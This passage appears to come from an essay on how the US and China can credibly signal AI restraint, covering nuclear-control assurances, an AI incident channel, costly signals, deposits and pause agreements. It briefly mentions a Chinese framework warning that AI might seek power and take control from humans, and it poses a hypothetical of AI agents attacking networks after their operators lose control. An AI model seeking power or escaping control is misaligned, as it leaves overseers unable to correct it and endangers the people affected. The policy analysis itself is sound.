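Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to both governments, the two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently.

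The nuclear assurance does fairly well on the Farrell–Rabin tests. It is self-committing for any government that fears an accidental launch, because such a government wants humans in charge whatever its rival does. It is also partly self-signaling. A state that had automated its retaliation to deter an attack would want its rivals to know, so it would have no reason to deny it. But a state that had automated launches to save time might prefer to hide it.

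Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would respect a limit on automating launch decisions. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for such automation and suggest that it might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Even a fully believable promise about nuclear launches reveals little about AI development, because a dominant racer can keep it without slowing down.

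Chinese officials have spoken more directly about loss of control. China signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which mentions unintended problems of control, and its Global AI Governance Initiative that year called for AI to remain under human control. A Chinese standards committee went further in September 2024, warning in a safety framework that AI might one day seek power and try to take control from humans.

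The framework is better evidence than a speech to foreigners because it also gives guidance to Chinese developers, and a government that wanted them to ignore safety would have less reason to publish it. But China released it in English too, and a country that trails in AI would benefit if its warnings slowed the leader. A government can also take loss of control seriously and still race while spending more on control.

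When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, China and the US agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that both sides confirmed the agreement and that Xi said AI must develop under human control. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

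A racer would also want an incident channel, since it reduces the risk of accidental war without slowing anyone down. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of restraint, but the channel could still be useful. Suppose American AI agents are attacking Chinese networks, and Beijing is 70% sure that it's an accident. If Washington says, "We have lost control of them," Beijing should stay at 70%, because an attacker would say the same. Now suppose Washington sends information that lets Beijing shut the agents down. If a government would do this 90% of the time after an accident and 10% of the time during an attack, Beijing's confidence should rise to about 95%. This message would contain evidence that Beijing could check, so it would not be cheap talk.

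President Trump's remarks varied that autumn. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" from the same period. By early November, according to Reuters, he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

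Chinese analysts could read the president's softer language as growing fear, but the change also came around the midterm elections, when most Americans wanted AI companies to do more to prevent harm. A president with no fear might have softened his language for that reason. His insistence on staying ahead of China hardly changed, and Beijing can learn more about the terms of any slowdown from that insistence than from the softer words. But Beijing still can't tell from it whether he would slow down if China verifiably did or would find a reason not to.

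### Who is listening, and who can keep the promise?

Leaders often address voters and rivals at once. In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, the Nixon administration put American forces on worldwide alert to show resolve to the Soviet Union. Katagiri and Min recount that many Soviet leaders thought Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. Beijing could likewise mistake a sincere American warning about AI for domestic politics, and Washington could dismiss a Chinese one as propaganda aimed at other countries.

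Foreign governments may also mistake a company's statements for its government's position. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports that Chinese military researchers connected the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, with American state power. It warns that rivals might believe the companies and the government are more closely tied than they are. Beijing may therefore take an AI company's call for tighter controls on chips for China as a statement of American policy. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that governments and companies could use this to their advantage by coordinating what they say and do.

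A leader who means a promise may not be able to keep it. Suppose Beijing is 90% sure that an American president is sincere, 80% sure that the promise will survive the next election, and 80% sure that agencies and companies will follow it. If these are independent, Beijing can be only 58% confident of American restraint. With an L of 40 in the earlier example, it would need to be 73% confident. Biden affirmed human control of nuclear weapons two months before he left office, so China also had to consider what his successor would do. Outsiders know even less about how the Chinese state would carry out a promise by Xi.

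Domestic opponents of an agreement can exploit any remaining doubt about a rival's compliance. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Opponents of a complete ban had stressed the assumptions under which a cheat could best muffle an explosion in a cavern. Critics of an AI agreement could make similar arguments about hidden data centres, and would find it even easier to attack an assurance that came with no monitoring. Daley adds that monitoring can't create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

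The largest obstacle may be what each side already believes. Suppose China is 95% sure that the United States is a dominant racer. If a sincere American government is twice as likely as an insincere one to make some statement, hearing it raises China's confidence that the government is sincere only from 5% to about 10%. To raise it to 73%, a sincere government would have to be about 51 times as likely as an insincere one to make the statement, and hardly any costless statement could meet that standard.

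A government may distrust a rival's gesture even when making it does the rival political harm. When the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat visited Israel in 1977, his foreign minister resigned and the Arab League expelled Egypt. Maddux and colleagues note that Israeli defence officials still worried that the visit was a trick.

If each side thinks the other is bound to race, both will race, and each will then take the other's conduct as proof that it was right. Rendall and colleagues think the American belief about China may be wrong, since China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They point out that a congressional commission nevertheless recommended in 2024 that the United States start a programme like the Manhattan Project to get human-level AI first. American officials who accept their view could respond to what China is doing without having to judge whether Xi is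 sincere.

### When AI might make one state dominant

The United States may one day need to assure China that it won't use a lead in AI to destroy the Chinese state. Patell and Guest study this problem, assuming that powerful AI might give one country a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in everything indefinitely. They are not sure that such an advantage is possible. But if a rival feared that the United States would gain one, it might attack first, so the United States would have a selfish reason to reassure it.

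A promise that was worth keeping may become worth breaking once other countries can no longer retaliate. Sartori's mechanism is weakest in this case, because a state that expects to dominate the world has little use for its reputation with other states. Patell and Guest expect that breaking a promise would still do some harm to the state's reputation, but doubt that this would be enough to make it keep its word. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit.

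The second difficulty is that a government can change, either because new people take office or because the same people become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Even a sincere assurance from today's president is weak evidence of what a much more powerful successor would do. The archival evidence helps little here, because most of the cases in Trager's book concern intentions over the following days, weeks or months.

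Spending money on a signal doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 10 to a restrained United States, and 50 to an aggressive one that would go on to dominate its rivals. An aggressive United States would match any amount that a restrained one would pay. This reverses the earlier example, in which a sincere developer would give up more than a racer to be believed.

A deposit that the United States would lose only by breaking its promise works better. If the deposit is worth 60, the aggressive state would lose more than it gained by attacking, while the restrained state would get its money back. But AI might create so much wealth that a deposit that looks enormous today would seem trivial later. The rival would also have to trust that somebody could still withhold the deposit from a dominant United States.

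Pauses can also become harder to sustain over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to stop advancing their AI while their computing power keeps growing. More computing power lets a country that cheats catch up faster, so the other has less time to respond, and deterring a breach takes more monitoring. In one example, the agreement is worth keeping for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable. A government could therefore sincerely promise a five-year pause that both sides would have reason to abandon in the second year.

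Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where the rival is unsure. Suppose China thinks there is a 30% chance that decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China. Multiplied together, these give a 6% risk of destruction. If China would attack at any risk above 5%, lowering its estimate of the last chance from 40% to 30% would prevent a war, because the overall risk would fall to 4.5%.

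A costless assurance probably can't inform a rival on its own, since every kind of American government would give it to prevent an attack. But Patell and Guest think that sustained diplomacy gives some evidence of a government's priorities, and that repeating it helps show whether those priorities have changed. They suggest combining it with other measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI systems should behave. Chinese officials could read those documents, but they couldn't be sure that a secret military model followed them.
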